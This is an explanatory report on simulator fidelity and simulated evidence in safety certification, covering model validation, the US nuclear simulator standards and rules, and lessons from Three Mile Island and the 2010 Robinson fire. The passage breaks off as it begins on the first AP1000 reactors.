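# Simulator Fidelity Standards and Simulated Evidence in Safety Certification

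## What simulator fidelity means and what simulation is asked to prove

A simulator is a device or program that imitates a real system so that people can practise on it or learn from it without the cost and danger of using the real one. Its fidelity is how closely it matches the real system in appearance, controls and behaviour. Regulators in several dangerous industries have had to decide how much fidelity is enough. Reactor operators in the United States take their operating test on a copy of their own plant's control room, and airline pilots learn new aircraft types in simulators that aviation authorities grade by level. Some regulators also accept computer models as evidence that a machine or a medical treatment is safe. AI companies now test their models in simulated workplaces and cite the results when they argue that a model is safe to release.

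### Examining a person and testing a machine

Simulation has two uses in safety regulation. The first is to train and examine people. The trainee operates a simulator instead of the real machine, and an instructor judges the trainee's performance. Other people assess the machine's safety separately, using other evidence. The second use is to assess the machine itself. An engineer runs a model to find out whether a wing will hold or how far a car will slide, then submits the result to a regulator to support a claim about the wing or the car. A result submitted for this purpose is simulated evidence.

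A training simulator has to evoke the right behaviour in people, whereas simulated evidence has to predict accurately. Suppose that a pressure gauge in a training simulator reads 3% low after a pump fails. Operators still get the practice they need if they see the needle fall, hear the alarm, open the right procedure and start the backup pump. But a calculation of whether a pipe will burst is useless with the same 3% error if the pipe has only a 2% margin. Conversely, a program with no control panel may predict the pressure very accurately but would not train operators.

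Researchers sometimes draw this distinction between kinds of equipment. *A Graded Approach to Simulators* (Gideon and Boring, 2023) reserves "simulator" for something that responds to human operators in real time and "simulation" for a model that runs without them. These terms are useful, but one device can do both jobs. For example, designers of new nuclear control rooms put operators into a simulator to find out whether the design works, so what they learn is about the control room.

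The same simulator may be good for examining an operator but poor for measuring how often operators make mistakes. Gideon and Boring discuss attempts at such measurement. If an analyst puts the chance of some error at 0.001, the error should occur about once in 1,000 attempts, and nobody can realistically run crews through a simulator that many times for each kind of error. Researchers can set up a situation that provokes the mistake, but then they no longer measure how often it arises by itself. An afternoon in the simulator is enough to examine one operator, but it provides almost no information about rare events.

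### Kinds of fidelity, and what carries over

Physical fidelity is how closely a simulator looks and feels like the real equipment, and functional fidelity is how closely it behaves like it. The two vary independently. A part-task simulator, which covers a single subsystem such as the turbine controls, may behave very accurately while reproducing little of the control room. Gideon and Boring also use "physical fidelity" to mean the number of plant systems a simulator includes, so they give a high physical rating to a simple overview display of a whole plant, although it hardly resembles a control panel. It seems better to treat appearance and scope separately.

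A simulator has psychological fidelity when its task makes the same demands on a person's attention and judgement as the real one. A driving simulator with superb graphics but an empty road has little psychological fidelity, because the driver never has to watch for pedestrians.

The purpose of simulator training is transfer, the extent to which skill gained in the simulator carries over to the real system. If student pilots normally need ten hours in an aircraft to reach some standard, but only seven after five hours in a simulator, the five simulator hours have saved three aircraft hours. Transfer can also be harmful. Negative training teaches a response that is wrong on the real system, as when a driving simulator with too light a brake pedal teaches people to press too gently in a car.

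*Fidelity in simulation-based training in diverse professions* compares several fields and finds that increased fidelity does not always improve transfer of training. Gerathewhol (1969) was already looking beyond physical similarity in *Fidelity of simulation and transfer of training*, a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration. A cardboard panel might be enough for a beginner learning where the switches are, but accident training needs accurate physics. If the simulated plant responds wrongly to a leak, a crew that practises on it will learn the wrong response, and a realistic room will only make them more confident in it.

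### Showing that a model matches reality

Engineers check a model in two steps, verification and validation. Verification checks that the software solves the model's equations correctly, for example by giving it a problem with a known exact answer. Validation checks the model's output against measurements of the real system, for example by running a real pump at the simulated settings and comparing the pressures. Software that correctly solves the wrong equations can pass verification but fail validation.

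In its handbook on models and simulations, NASA (2026) advises engineers to finish verification before comparing a model with measurements. If they skip verification and the model disagrees with the measurements, they may blame the theory for a coding mistake. If the model agrees, two mistakes may have cancelled out, in which case the agreement is no reason to expect it in situations they did not test.

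Validation also needs a tolerance, the largest permitted difference between the simulator's output and the reference data in a given test. With a tolerance of 2% and a measured pressure of 50 bar, the model must give between 49 and 51 bar. NASA wants engineers to set such criteria before testing starts, because a team that is short of money and has already seen the results will be inclined to find them acceptable.

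A model's validated range is the set of conditions in which it has been compared in this way and found close enough. A model of a car's air resistance that agrees with wind-tunnel data from 80 to 160 km/h is validated only for those speeds. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) calls this range the "domain of validation" and distinguishes it from the model's limits, the wider region in which the program still produces results.

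How good a match has to be depends on the context of use. Pathmanathan (2024), in *Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation for medical devices*, paraphrases an engineering standard that defines context of use as the model's role and scope in answering the question of interest. A model of an artificial heart valve might be good enough for choosing which of three prototypes to build, but far from good enough to replace the durability test on the finished valve. A model's credibility is how far it can be trusted for one such use. In its guidance for medical device makers, *Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation in medical device submissions* (2023), the US Food and Drug Administration observes that submissions often lack a clear rationale for why a model is credible for its context of use. The guidance covers models built from physics or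 known mechanisms and excludes machine-learning models.

A close match is only part of a simulation's credibility. Freyer and Düser (2023), in *A study on the transformation of virtual validation methods in the development of new vehicles*, point out that one engineer used to build, run and interpret a simulation, and knew where it could be trusted. Now some specialists build the parts, others join them, and others run the result. Each part may be valid in its own range without anyone knowing what the whole simulation can be trusted for. Freyer and Düser therefore count the development process, the skills of the people and the traceability of the data as parts of credibility.

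### A worked example

In a hypothetical cooling loop, pressure rises with the plant's power. Engineers compare a model with measurements at five power levels, using a tolerance of 2%.

| Power | Measured pressure (bar) | Model (bar) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40.0 | 40.6 | +1.5% |
| 60% | 46.0 | 46.3 | +0.7% |
| 70% | 52.0 | 51.9 | −0.2% |
| 85% | 61.0 | 60.4 | −1.0% |
| 100% | 70.0 | 68.9 | −1.6% |

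The model passes at every measured power level. At 75% power, where nobody took a measurement, it gives 54.8 bar. Since 75% lies between two levels that matched, the engineers can reasonably expect the real pressure to be within 2% or so of that figure, roughly 53.7 to 55.9 bar, if nothing abrupt happens between those levels. This is still an inference. A valve that opens at 73% power would invalidate it, and would not show up in the table. NASA's handbook calls a single successful comparison "point validation", and validity over a range depends on the reasons for expecting the model to hold between such points. The good fit is also weaker evidence if the engineers adjusted the model until it matched these five measurements, because the adjustment partly produced the fit. The handbook's remedy is to adjust the model on some of the data and test it on the rest.

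At 10% power the program still returns a pressure, 18.0 bar. The five measurements happen to lie on a straight line. If the real loop followed that line down to 10%, its pressure there would be 16.0 bar, and the model would be about an eighth too high, some six times the tolerance. This is because the model runs slightly high at one end of the table and slightly low at the other, and that small error in slope produces a large error far from the measurements. Even this is a favorable case, because the straight line would no longer apply if operators switched off one of two pumps at low power. The five matches therefore don't support any claim about the pressure at 10%, though the 18.0 bar figure might help someone plan a measurement there. Under NASA's standard, anyone who uses a model outside its validated range must attach a warning that states the type of limit exceeded, by how much, and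 the likely consequences for the result.

Now suppose that a relief valve sticks open at 75% power, and that the model contains no relief valve. The program still gives 54.8 bar while the real loop loses its pressure. The five comparisons have no bearing on this fault, and a hundred more with a working valve would not help. In one way this case is worse than the 10% one, where the power level shows that the model is outside its range, because at 75% nothing triggers a warning. Someone can discover the omission only by reading the list of the model's assumptions and simplifications, which NASA also requires its engineers to keep, and thinking of the valve.

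### Standards, endorsements and rules

The documents that set fidelity requirements are easily confused but differ in legal force. A consensus standard is a technical document that engineers, companies and often regulators' staff agree on through a recognised standards body, and it is not legally binding by itself. ANSI's *Nuclear Power Plant Simulators for Use in Operator Training and Examination* (2018) is the consensus standard for American control-room simulators. It covers full-scope simulators, which reproduce the whole control room and the systems that operators run from it.

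An endorsement is a regulator's announcement that following a standard is an acceptable way to meet its requirements. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) endorses standards in regulatory guides. Compliance with a guide is voluntary, and a company may propose another method if it can justify it. In practice the endorsed route is surely easier, since the regulator has already accepted it.

A binding rule is law, such as the eCFR's *Simulation facilities*, a section of the US federal regulations. It requires a simulator that copies a particular plant to "demonstrate expected plant response" to operators' actions and to normal, transient and accident conditions. The rule contains no percentages. It requires enough scope and fidelity for the required exercises, and the detailed criteria are in the voluntary standard. A regulator can also make a standard binding by incorporating it into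 law by reference, as the NRC does in its regulation "Codes and Standards".

Endorsement applies to a particular edition of a standard and can lag behind that edition's approval. The standards institute approved the 2018 edition of the simulator standard in October 2019. The NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guide* (2026), which proposes to endorse that edition, came out more than six years later.

### Four questions for any simulator

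Ideally, a simulator is compared with its reference system, the specific real plant, aircraft or vehicle that it copies. But few plants have had the accidents that their operators train for, so measurements are scarce where training matters most. The definitions in the NRC's preliminary draft *Nuclear Power Plant Simulation Facilities for Use in Operator Training, License Examinations* (2022) allow comparison with "actual or predicted" plant performance. Predicted performance comes from another model, and agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement with a plant.

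A regulator, a standards committee, or the organisation that wants to use the result may set the tolerance. NASA's standard, for instance, sets no passing level for a model's credibility. It requires engineers to assess and report the level, and leaves the decision-makers to judge whether it is enough.

Simulator qualification is a regulator's acceptance of a simulator for stated uses, which might include replacing a practice session, an examination, or some of the experience a trainee would otherwise gain on the real machine. Simulated evidence usually replaces a physical test. The more a simulator replaces, the fewer chances there are to discover the simulator's errors by using the real system.

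An unchanged simulator can stop matching its plant when the plant gets a new pump or a fresh load of fuel. The American nuclear rule therefore requires performance tests throughout the simulator's life and the correction of any discrepancies they reveal. If trainees use the simulator to gain the reactor-control experience that a licence requires, its model must also replicate the plant's most recent core load.

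## Nuclear control-room simulators after Three Mile Island

American rules on control-room simulators are largely a response to the accident at the Three Mile Island 2 reactor in Pennsylvania. At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, several pieces of equipment failed there, and the operators' mistakes turned a minor fault into severe damage to the reactor. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, concluded in *The Need For Change* (1979) that little would have happened if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. They cut it back because an instrument seemed to show that the reactor had plenty of water. The commission also found that the simulator used to train them could not have produced the combination of readings they saw that morning.

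### Rising level, falling pressure

Three Mile Island 2 was a pressurised water reactor, in which water flows in a loop through the core at a pressure high enough to keep it liquid at around 300 °C. The loop connects to a tank called the pressuriser, which holds water with steam above it. Heaters raise the pressure by making steam, and a cold spray lowers it by condensing steam. As long as the rest of the loop is full of liquid, the water level in the pressuriser is a good guide to how much water the reactor has. If an ordinary pipe leaks, the level and pressure fall together.

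In 1979 the leak was at the top of the pressurizer, where a relief valve had stuck open. As steam escaped, the pressure fell. This lowered the boiling point of the water, so water elsewhere in the loop began to boil. The new steam took up far more room than the water it came from, and it pushed water up into the pressurizer towards the open valve. The water level there therefore rose while the reactor was losing water. The operators took the high level to mean the system had too much water, so they throttled the pumps that were replacing the lost water.

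Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactor's steam system, also ran the simulator. The commission found that before the accident nobody had programmed it to show pressurizer level rising while coolant pressure dropped, and that simulator training did not cover accidents with several failures. A trainee could have practised leaks on it repeatedly without seeing the two readings move in opposite directions. Each session in which both fell would have strengthened the rule that misled the crew, so this is a plausible case of negative training.

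The licensing examination did not expose the problem. Candidates from Three Mile Island had scored above the national average on the NRC's examinations and operating tests, and the plant's training programme met the agency's standard. A candidate could fail the section on emergency procedures and still pass on the overall average.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island recounts that thirteen months before the accident, a senior Babcock & Wilcox engineer warned colleagues about a similar accident in which operators had mistakenly turned off the emergency cooling. Operators received no new instructions. The company's trainers also had little contact with its plant designers. It seems likely that the company had the knowledge it needed to correct its simulator, but that this knowledge never reached the people who ran it.

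The simulator was only one of several causes. The commission also blamed confusing procedures and training that gave operators too shallow an understanding of the plant. A correct model would have helped only if an instructor had chosen to simulate that valve sticking open.

Other simulators had the same weakness. After the accident, the NRC considered getting a simulator for its own staff, and Brookhaven National Laboratory studied the existing ones. The NRC's *Task I.A.4*, which describes how the agency handled the simulator items in its post-accident action plan, reports that Brookhaven found them unacceptable for anything other than near-normal conditions. They were notably poor at simulating "two-phase" conditions, in which steam and water are mixed, as they were in the damaged reactor, so they were unreliable for training operators to handle that kind of accident.

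Computing speed was probably part of the reason. A training simulator has to run in real time, and the computers of the 1970s could not solve detailed equations for boiling coolant that quickly. The NRC faced a harder version of this problem when it tried to develop a computer that would predict the course of an accident faster than the accident unfolded, so that operators could act on the prediction. After two years of research, it concluded that no such computer could be both accurate enough and fast enough. It settled for a system that displayed the results of its existing safety calculations to analysts.

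### From a voluntary standard to a legal duty

The American Nuclear Society published the first simulator standard, ANS-3.5, *Nuclear Power Plant Simulators for Use in Operator Training*, in January 1979, two months before the accident. According to its foreword, the standard aimed to set minimum performance and configuration criteria for effective training.

Engineers were already revising the standard within a year. Elliott (1980), who managed training services at Babcock & Wilcox, circulated a draft in *Nuclear Power Plant Simulators for Use in Operator Training* that would have required every simulator to reproduce at least 75 abnormal and emergency conditions. The accident's influence is easy to see in the list, which covers large and small coolant breaks "including demonstration of saturation condition", the point at which the coolant starts to boil. The draft also called for simulators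 that could run several malfunctions at once or one after another. The committee may have changed the draft before publishing the second edition in April 1981.

In the same month the NRC issued Regulatory Guide 1.149, which endorsed the standard. The standard required a simulator to match its reference plant closely, but the reference plant did not have to be the one where the trainees worked. The guide explicitly did not address how similar the simulator had to be to the trainees' own plant. A simulator could therefore copy one plant accurately and be used to train the crew of another with different controls and behaviour.

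The NRC had planned to review every simulator against the guide. But in 1983, the agency explains, Congress directed it through the Nuclear Waste Policy Act to establish requirements for operating tests on simulators, so it had to write a regulation. Under the approach it chose, a company would certify its own simulator if it copied the plant, and the NRC would audit it only when someone saw a need or asked for an audit. The staff expected to do full reviews only for about six companies that wanted to use something other than a copy of their plant.

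The resulting rule of March 1987 required every operating test to include work on a simulator as well as a walk through the plant. Companies had until 26 May 1991 to provide a simulator. All eventually bought one of their own plant or of a near-identical unit. By 2011 the NRC counted 72 simulators, serving 104 reactors and about 4,500 licensed operators.

The standard continued to change. The table combines the American Nuclear Society's (2019) history of the standard's editions with the guide's revision dates from the NRC's *Power Reactors (Division 1)*.

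| Edition of ANS-3.5 | Main change | NRC endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| January 1979 | First requirements for full-scope simulators | – |
| April 1981 | More detailed specifications | April 1981 |
| October 1985 | Improved testing methods | April 1987 |
| March 1993 | Simulator testing combined with the training process | April 1996 |
| April 1998 | Scenario-based testing | October 2001 |
| September 2009 | Core performance and post-event testing | April 2011 |
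| 2018 (approved October 2019) | Fixed list of malfunctions removed; new reactor designs covered | Draft, April 2026 |

### The estimate behind the simulators

In the early 1980s, staff at Pacific Northwest Laboratory estimated for the NRC what better simulators would be worth. They had help from General Physics Corporation, which sold training services and helped power companies buy simulators. They considered 134 operating and planned reactors and assumed that companies would buy simulators that matched their own sites.

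The analysts assumed that better simulators would cut operator errors by 30% on average, and put this figure into a risk model of a representative plant. For pressurised water reactors, the estimated frequency of core melts fell from 8.2 to 6.9 per 100,000 years of reactor operation. The analysts assumed the same proportional reduction for boiling water reactors, the other main American type, which lowered that estimate from 3.7 to 3.1. The 30% cut in errors reduced the estimated frequency of core melts by 16%, presumably because many accident sequences in the model did not depend on operators.

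The reactors had an average of about 28 years of life left, or about 3,800 reactor-years in total. Over that time, the expected number of core melts avoided was 0.04, which is roughly a one in 25 chance of preventing one. The NRC estimated the benefit to the public at 150,000 man-rem. A man-rem is a unit of collective radiation dose. If 1,000 people each receive a tenth of a rem, their collective dose is 100 man-rem.

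The analysts estimated that 62 new simulators would be enough, since neighbouring reactors could share one and some sites already had one or were near the end of their lives. At $7 million each, the simulators would cost $434 million, and new training materials would raise the initial cost to about $470 million. Operation and maintenance over the life of the plants would add $530 million, and the NRC's own costs would add just under $10 million. The total was about $1,010 million, or roughly $6,700 for each man-rem avoided.

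The assumed 30% reduction in errors is the weak point of the analysis. The analysts wrote that they had no studies relating human error rates to the realism of simulator training, and that their estimate was "based primarily on PNL engineering judgment". Every later benefit figure depends on this guess. If the benefit is proportional to the reduction in errors, a 10% reduction would avert only 50,000 man-rem for the same money. The NRC gave the project a high priority and noted that the estimated benefit was so large that no reasonable error in the costs would change the ranking. But this reasoning did not address a possible error in the 30%, on which the benefit depended.

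The case for the simulators was still good without an exact figure for their effect on error rates. Brookhaven had found that existing simulators modelled accidents badly, and Three Mile Island had shown how a wrong expectation could damage a reactor. This was enough to conclude that operators should practise on simulators that reproduced boiling when it would occur in their plant. But the NRC could not use the calculation to determine how much the simulators would improve safety.

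Later evidence does not fill the gap well. The comparison of professions in the previous section found that higher fidelity does not always improve transfer, so an average gain of 30% can't be taken for granted. The NRC had long experience examining operators on plant-specific simulators and relied on it for its next decision, in 2001. However, it reported how realistic the exercises looked to its staff, not a measured change in operators' errors.

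### When simulator time became experience

Until 2001, each applicant for an operator's licence had to perform five significant control manipulations on the real reactor. These actions change its power or its reactivity, the tendency of the chain reaction to speed up or die away. The NRC's *Operator License Eligibility and Use of Simulation Facilities in Operator Licensing* (2001) allowed applicants to perform them on a plant-specific simulator instead. Before 1987, the agency had held that simulator experience was not necessarily equivalent to experience in the plant, and both industry and the public had agreed. The agency cited faster computers, better models and 14 years of successful simulator use as reasons for the 2001 change.

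Twelve of the 15 people and organisations that commented were in favour, including a society of reactor operators. The critics' main objection was that simulators don't reproduce the stress of a real plant, because trainees know that the worst outcome of a mistake is a reset. One commenter feared that operators without experience of the real plant would make more errors under pressure. The NRC answered that routine power changes cause little stress compared with a serious accident, real or simulated. In about 15 years of observing examinations, its staff had seen no difference in how people behaved during control manipulations in simulators and in real control rooms. Applicants would also continue to work in the real control room under supervision.

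This is reasonable evidence for routine manipulations, which are all the rule change covered. It is much weaker evidence for emergencies, since examiners see plenty of simulated ones but hardly any real ones to compare them with. One commenter pointed out that some licensed operators had never seen a real reactor trip (an automatic or manual emergency shutdown). The NRC conceded this and concluded that good simulators mattered all the more. That is true, but the same lack of exposure means that fewer operators can tell from experience when a simulated emergency looks wrong.

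The same rule no longer required companies to certify their simulators or to send the NRC test reports every four years. The agency had found these reports to be of "minimal value". A commenter saw a contradiction in relying more on simulators while asking for less paperwork about them. The NRC replied that companies still had to run the tests and keep the results for its inspectors.

The commenter turned out to have a point. By early 2004, inspections under the new rule had led the NRC to raise concerns about how some companies were testing their simulators. In answers to industry questions, it listed insufficient test scope and fidelity criteria among the main problems. But it regarded the cases as mostly plant-specific and saw no need to bring back certification.

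### What the regulation requires

The current regulation, 10 CFR 55.46, still has its 2001 text. It requires simulators to reproduce the expected plant response, and sets a stricter condition for those on which applicants gain their experience. On these simulators, significant control manipulations must run without exceptions to procedure or in simulator performance, and without departures from the approved scenario (eCFR). An exercise should therefore not count if an instructor has to tell a trainee to ignore a frozen gauge.

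Companies must keep each test result for four years or until a newer one replaces it, and must show the NRC any failures still uncorrected at the time of an operating test or inspection. A company needs the NRC's approval to examine operators on its plant or on a simulator that does not copy its plant. It must describe the equipment and, for a simulator, supply performance test results.

During the 2001 rulemaking, an industry group asked the NRC to let simulator models "reasonably represent" the reactor's current fuel load. The NRC insisted on "replicate" and explained that the word meant operating within the tolerances of the industry standard.

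### How the five tests work

A *steady-state test* compares the simulator with the plant while both run at constant power. In its answers of 2003 and 2004, the NRC gave the tolerance under the 1998 edition as 2% for certain parameters, and any result outside that tolerance fails.

Elliott's 1980 draft shows how engineers might carry out such a test. They would run the simulator at about four power levels for which they had plant data. Critical readings, such as reactor power, coolant temperature, feedwater flow and electrical output, had to match the plant data within 2%. Less important ones could differ by 10%, or by more if the difference did not detract from training. The engineers would then hold the simulator at full power for an hour and record the values every ten minutes, and no value could drift by more than 2%. They also had to check mass and energy balances, such as whether the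 heat from the reactor matched the electricity generated. These checks can catch a model whose readings are each nearly right but inconsistent with each other.

The size of a percentage tolerance depends on whether it applies to the measured value or to the instrument's range. For a coolant temperature of 300 °C, 2% of the value is 6 °C, but 2% of an instrument range from 270 to 330 °C is 1.2 °C. The 2018 edition has an appendix with examples of how to apply the tolerances, including a table of temperature ranges.

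A *transient test* covers a rapid change, such as a turbine trip or a loss of feedwater. The 1980 draft required readings to change in the right direction and by the right amount. The 1998 edition's criteria, as the NRC set them out, are looser. Readings must move in the expected direction, and the simulator must produce every alarm and automatic action the plant would produce and no others.

The alarm criteria still provide a rough check on the size of a change. Suppose a leak lowers the pressure from 150 bar to 100 in the real plant but only to 120 in the simulator. Both readings fall, so the simulator meets the direction criterion. If emergency pumps start automatically at 110 bar, they start in the plant but not in the simulator, and the simulator fails. If they start at 130 bar, and no other alarm or automatic action lies between 120 and 100, the simulator passes despite the 20-bar error.

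A test that checked only the direction of change could have caught the Three Mile Island defect, because the simulator's pressurizer level did not rise when it should have. But the testers would have needed to know that the level should rise, and for most accidents that knowledge comes from a calculation or from experts. If the testers in 1978 had believed, as the operators did, that level and pressure fall together, they would have passed the simulator.

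A company asked the NRC what to do if a new model of an accident disagreed with the old one and there were no plant data. The NRC answered that either model might be wrong, and that a detailed engineering analysis would have to provide a best estimate. If the old model had serious errors, the company would have to determine how far it had mistrained its operators and retrain them where necessary.

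The 1998 edition introduced *scenario-based testing*, which checks the exercises that operators face. Earlier editions had relied on testing each system model and malfunction separately. Now a company runs a whole scenario, such as a pump failure followed by a leak, before using it for training or examination. The testers record the starting conditions, the faults they introduce, the key readings and the alarms, and they confirm that nothing unexpected happened. This can catch malfunctions that behave correctly alone but interact wrongly, which matters because Three Mile Island was an accident of combined failures.

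The weakness of using scenarios to test a simulator is that they are written to test operators. The NRC warned that old scenarios generally assumed the simulator behaved like the plant, so a crew's success in one did not prove that it did. The agency accepted that detailed comparisons of readings might be impractical for the later stages of emergency procedures, but it wanted experts at least to check that readings moved in the right direction and that the right alarms came on. Scenario tests also could not replace the steady-state and transient tests.

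The industry and the NRC did not agree on a common method until 2007, and the NRC endorsed it in 2011. The NRC applied the requirement to scenarios for licence examinations, annual requalification examinations and experience credit, but exempted routine training. This sensibly directs effort to the exercises that matter most for a licence, although operators can also learn bad habits from an error in a routine session.

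A reactor's response to its control rods depends on how much of its fuel is fresh and where that fuel sits, and both change at every refuelling. The 2009 edition therefore requires *core performance testing*, in which a company repeats the plant's own core tests on the simulator in each fuel cycle and must meet the same acceptance criteria. The committee added this test because the 2001 rule had allowed applicants to gain reactor-control experience on simulators, according to the American Nuclear Society's *ANS Issues Clarification on ANSI/ANS-3.5-2009* (2010). The standard does not prescribe a method, so each company must develop its own.

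*Post-event testing*, also new in 2009, uses real incidents. After an unplanned shutdown, for example, engineers set the simulator to the plant's conditions just before the event, introduce the same faults and operator actions, and compare the two sequences. The NRC encourages companies to do this within 120 days but does not require that deadline. Of the five tests, this one does the most to address the shortage of accident data, because it uses new data from each incident. An incident like the 2010 fire at the Robinson plant in South Carolina can test parts of a model that years of normal operation never reach, although the comparison comes too late to help the operators who were on shift.

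### Keeping up with the plant

According to the American Nuclear Society, the 2009 edition allowed a company up to 12 months to review a plant change and enter it in the simulator's design data, and up to 24 months in total to build it into the simulator. For a new plant or simulator, the limits were 18 and 30 months.

Operators could therefore spend two years practising on an outdated control room. The NRC's earlier answers had been stricter about examinations, for which it expected the simulator to match the plant as built in almost all circumstances. A company that wanted to delay a change until after an examination had to ask for approval and explain how it would prevent negative training. Otherwise, the agency noted, an applicant might demonstrate skills that the real plant no longer required.

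The company is mainly responsible for finding errors in its simulator. NRC inspectors visit every two years and review test records and lists of known defects, but they do not build their own model to check the company's. If they find that a simulator does not show the expected plant response, the company may not use it for licence examinations, requalification or experience credit until it is suitable again.

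### The 2018 edition and a draft guide

The latest edition of the standard removed its fixed list of malfunctions. The committee found that several items did not apply to new reactor designs, and that separate lists for each design would be unwieldy. Each plant now selects its malfunctions through a systematic analysis of what its operators need to learn. This suits new reactors better than an old list, but it leaves more to the analysts' judgement. The 1980 draft would have required every pressurised water reactor's simulator to demonstrate boiling coolant, even if no one at the plant had thought to include it.

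The committee also considered the 2011 Fukushima accident and decided to leave very long scenarios and emergency drills outside the standard. Companies may use simulators for them, but the standard's requirements concern operator training and examination. The American Nuclear Society also acknowledged that when plants run smoothly, operators have fewer chances to learn from unusual events and so depend more on the simulator. Smooth running also leaves fewer events for post-event testing.

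The 2018 edition was reaffirmed in 2024, and ANSI lists it as the most recent. Draft guide DG-1384 would endorse that edition and become the fifth revision of Regulatory Guide 1.149. The NRC invited comments on the draft until 15 May 2026 and does not appear to have issued a final version since. Until it does, the 2011 guide, which endorses the 2009 edition, remains in force.

An earlier working draft with the same number, from 2022, still discussed the 2009 edition. The NRC staff used that draft to describe amendments to the regulation for plants under construction. Recent experience licensing operators at new reactors, including AP1000s, had prompted the amendments. A reference plant would no longer have to exist, and a simulator could copy the core the company intended to load until the first fuel went in. As of July 2026, section 55.46 contained no provision for an intended core.

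## Two limits of nuclear simulators: the Robinson fire and the first AP1000 reactors

Staff at the H. B. Robinson plant were wrong about how one valve would respond to a loss of power. Their simulator contained the same mistake, which they discovered only after the 2010 fire. The operators had also practised responding to the loss of a coolant pump mostly at reduced power, and they misread the plant when they lost one at full power. A few years later, the companies building the first American AP1000 reactors had to examine operators on simulators of plants that did not yet exist.

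### A valve that closed only in the real plant

On the evening of 28 March 2010, a 4,160-volt cable at Robinson short-circuited and caught fire. The voltage dropped, one of the three reactor coolant pumps slowed down, and the reactor shut down automatically. Part of the plant's safety equipment lost power for about ten seconds, until an emergency diesel generator took over. The NRC inspection team's report, *H. B. Robinson Steam Electric Plant* (2010), reconstructs what happened next.

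The coolant pumps drive water through the core, and seals around their shafts keep that water in. If the seals overheat, they may fail and leak. Robinson had two ways to cool them. Charging pumps injected cool water into the seals, and a separate cooling circuit ran through a heat exchanger in each pump. When power returned after the ten-second gap, a valve in that circuit's return line closed and stopped the circuit's flow to all three pumps.

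The valve is supposed to close when the flow is too high, a sign that the heat exchanger may be broken. A relay signals high flow by switching off, so it gave a false signal when it lost power. The valve's motor lost power at the same moment and could not move. But the motor recovered while the relay was still giving the false signal, so the valve began to close, and its circuit then drove it fully shut.

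The simulator's model of the valve accounted for flow but not for the power supply, so operators who practised losing that supply saw the valve stay open. On the night of the fire, they took 39 minutes to discover that it had closed. Meanwhile, the charging pumps were draining their tank because an automatic switch to a larger tank had failed. The operators reopened the valve six minutes before the tank ran dry, so the seals had some cooling throughout. The NRC's analysts estimated that such an event had about a 1 in 24,000 chance of leading to core damage, which the agency considered a substantial risk.

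The error came from the plant's own records. The staff did not know that a brief loss of power would close the valve, and a plant procedure listed the wrong power source for the valve's control circuit. As at Three Mile Island, the simulator would probably have passed a test based on what the staff expected.

Yet the company already had the evidence from a 2008 test, in which operators switched the same equipment to its diesel generator and the valve closed. The flow had been steady, so high flow could not have been the cause. Staff reopened the valve about two hours later, and the company either overlooked the closure or did not pursue it. Comparing that test with the simulator would have exposed the error before the fire. Many plants run similar tests, which can supply some of the data that accidents rarely provide.

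The company found the error when it reviewed the fire, making the kind of comparison that post-event testing requires. It planned to correct the drawings and to modify the plant before restart so that a momentary loss of power would no longer close the valve, as was already the case in the simulator. The inspectors left for further review whether the simulator was accurate enough for exercises involving a loss of this cooling circuit.

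### What practice at half power taught

The fire also cut power to equipment that controlled the flow of steam. Several drain valves opened when they lost power, and steam kept escaping to the condenser after the reactor had shut down. This took heat out of the reactor coolant faster than usual. Water shrinks as it cools, so the pressure and the pressuriser level fell. Within eight minutes the pressure was low enough to start safety injection, the automatic emergency supply of water to the reactor.

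The operators could have stopped the cooldown by closing the main steam isolation valves, but they did not realise how large it was or that it had exceeded the plant's limit of 100 °F in an hour. It ended by luck after 33 minutes, when a worker entering a battery room apparently knocked a breaker handle, which cut power to some instruments and caused the valves to close automatically.

Two crew members told the inspectors they had known safety injection was coming, because a coolant pump had stopped. The cooldown looked like what they had seen on the simulator. One of them said that safety injection was the expected response when a reactor loses a pump and then trips. They thought they knew the cause, so they did not look for another.

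They had learned this from a scenario within the previous year, in which the reactor tripped from 50% power with one pump lost, and safety injection followed. In most other exercises with a failing pump, crews first reduced power quickly, so they again lost the pump at low power. The NRC team explained that safety injection is less likely at full power, and found no evidence that the company had ever simulated or discussed a similar failure at that level. In the scenario, safety injection was also triggered by a pressure difference between steam lines, rather than by low reactor coolant pressure as on the night of the fire.

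The inspectors reported no error in the simulator's response at 50% power. A perfect simulator would therefore have taught the crew the same lesson, and a scenario-based test would have passed the exercise. The operators applied a half-power result at full power, much as an engineer might use a model outside its validated range. Correcting the valve model would not have prevented this. The company needed to run the same failure at several power levels, so that crews would learn to treat safety injection at full power as a sign that something else was wrong.

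It is hard to say how much this training contributed to the crew's mistake, because the inspectors described a "potential cognitive bias" and relied on what operators remembered. Crews at Robinson also had a record of watching their instruments poorly. In four of the six sets of simulator evaluations the inspectors reviewed from 2008 to 2010, the plant's trainers had criticised how crews monitored or controlled important readings. One crew had not noticed that valves were releasing steam. The simulator had thus worked as an examination, but the company had not corrected the weakness it revealed.

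### Harder exercises

The fire was more complicated than any scenario in the operators' continuing training. One of the three people running the control room spent the first half hour on the fire procedure, which left the other two without an independent check of the panels. The company expected its crews to divide the work this way in a fire, but had not trained them to do so in a scenario that occupied one operator for so long.

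About four hours after the first fire, the crew caused another. They were following a procedure written for an undamaged plant, which included a step to reset some relays. Resetting them without checking that the original fault had cleared put power back into damaged equipment.

The inspectors thought that harder scenarios could have exposed weaknesses in the procedures and the simulator as well as in the operators. This seems right for the procedures and the division of work, but less certain for the valve. The simulator would have shown the valve open however hard the scenario was, and someone would still have had to ask whether that was correct.

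Each crew received a week of remedial training, which included three new scenarios as complex as the fire. NRC inspectors watched parts of this training for three crews and judged it effective. In *Sample Selections for Reviewing Licensed Operator Examinations and Training* (2010), the NRC then suggested that inspectors at all plants look for exercises with minimum staffing, people in unfamiliar roles, failed instruments and several procedures in use at once. It also reminded them that it sets no requirements for the quantity or content of simulator training in these programmes. The NRC could bar a faulty simulator from licence examinations, but it apparently had no similar power over a company that always practised pump failures at half power.

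### Simulators without a finished control room

The AP1000 is a pressurised water reactor designed by Westinghouse. Southern Nuclear was building two in Georgia, Vogtle 3 and 4, and another company was building V.C. Summer 2 and 3 in South Carolina. Both companies needed licensed operators before they could load fuel, so they had to hold examinations while the reactors were under construction.

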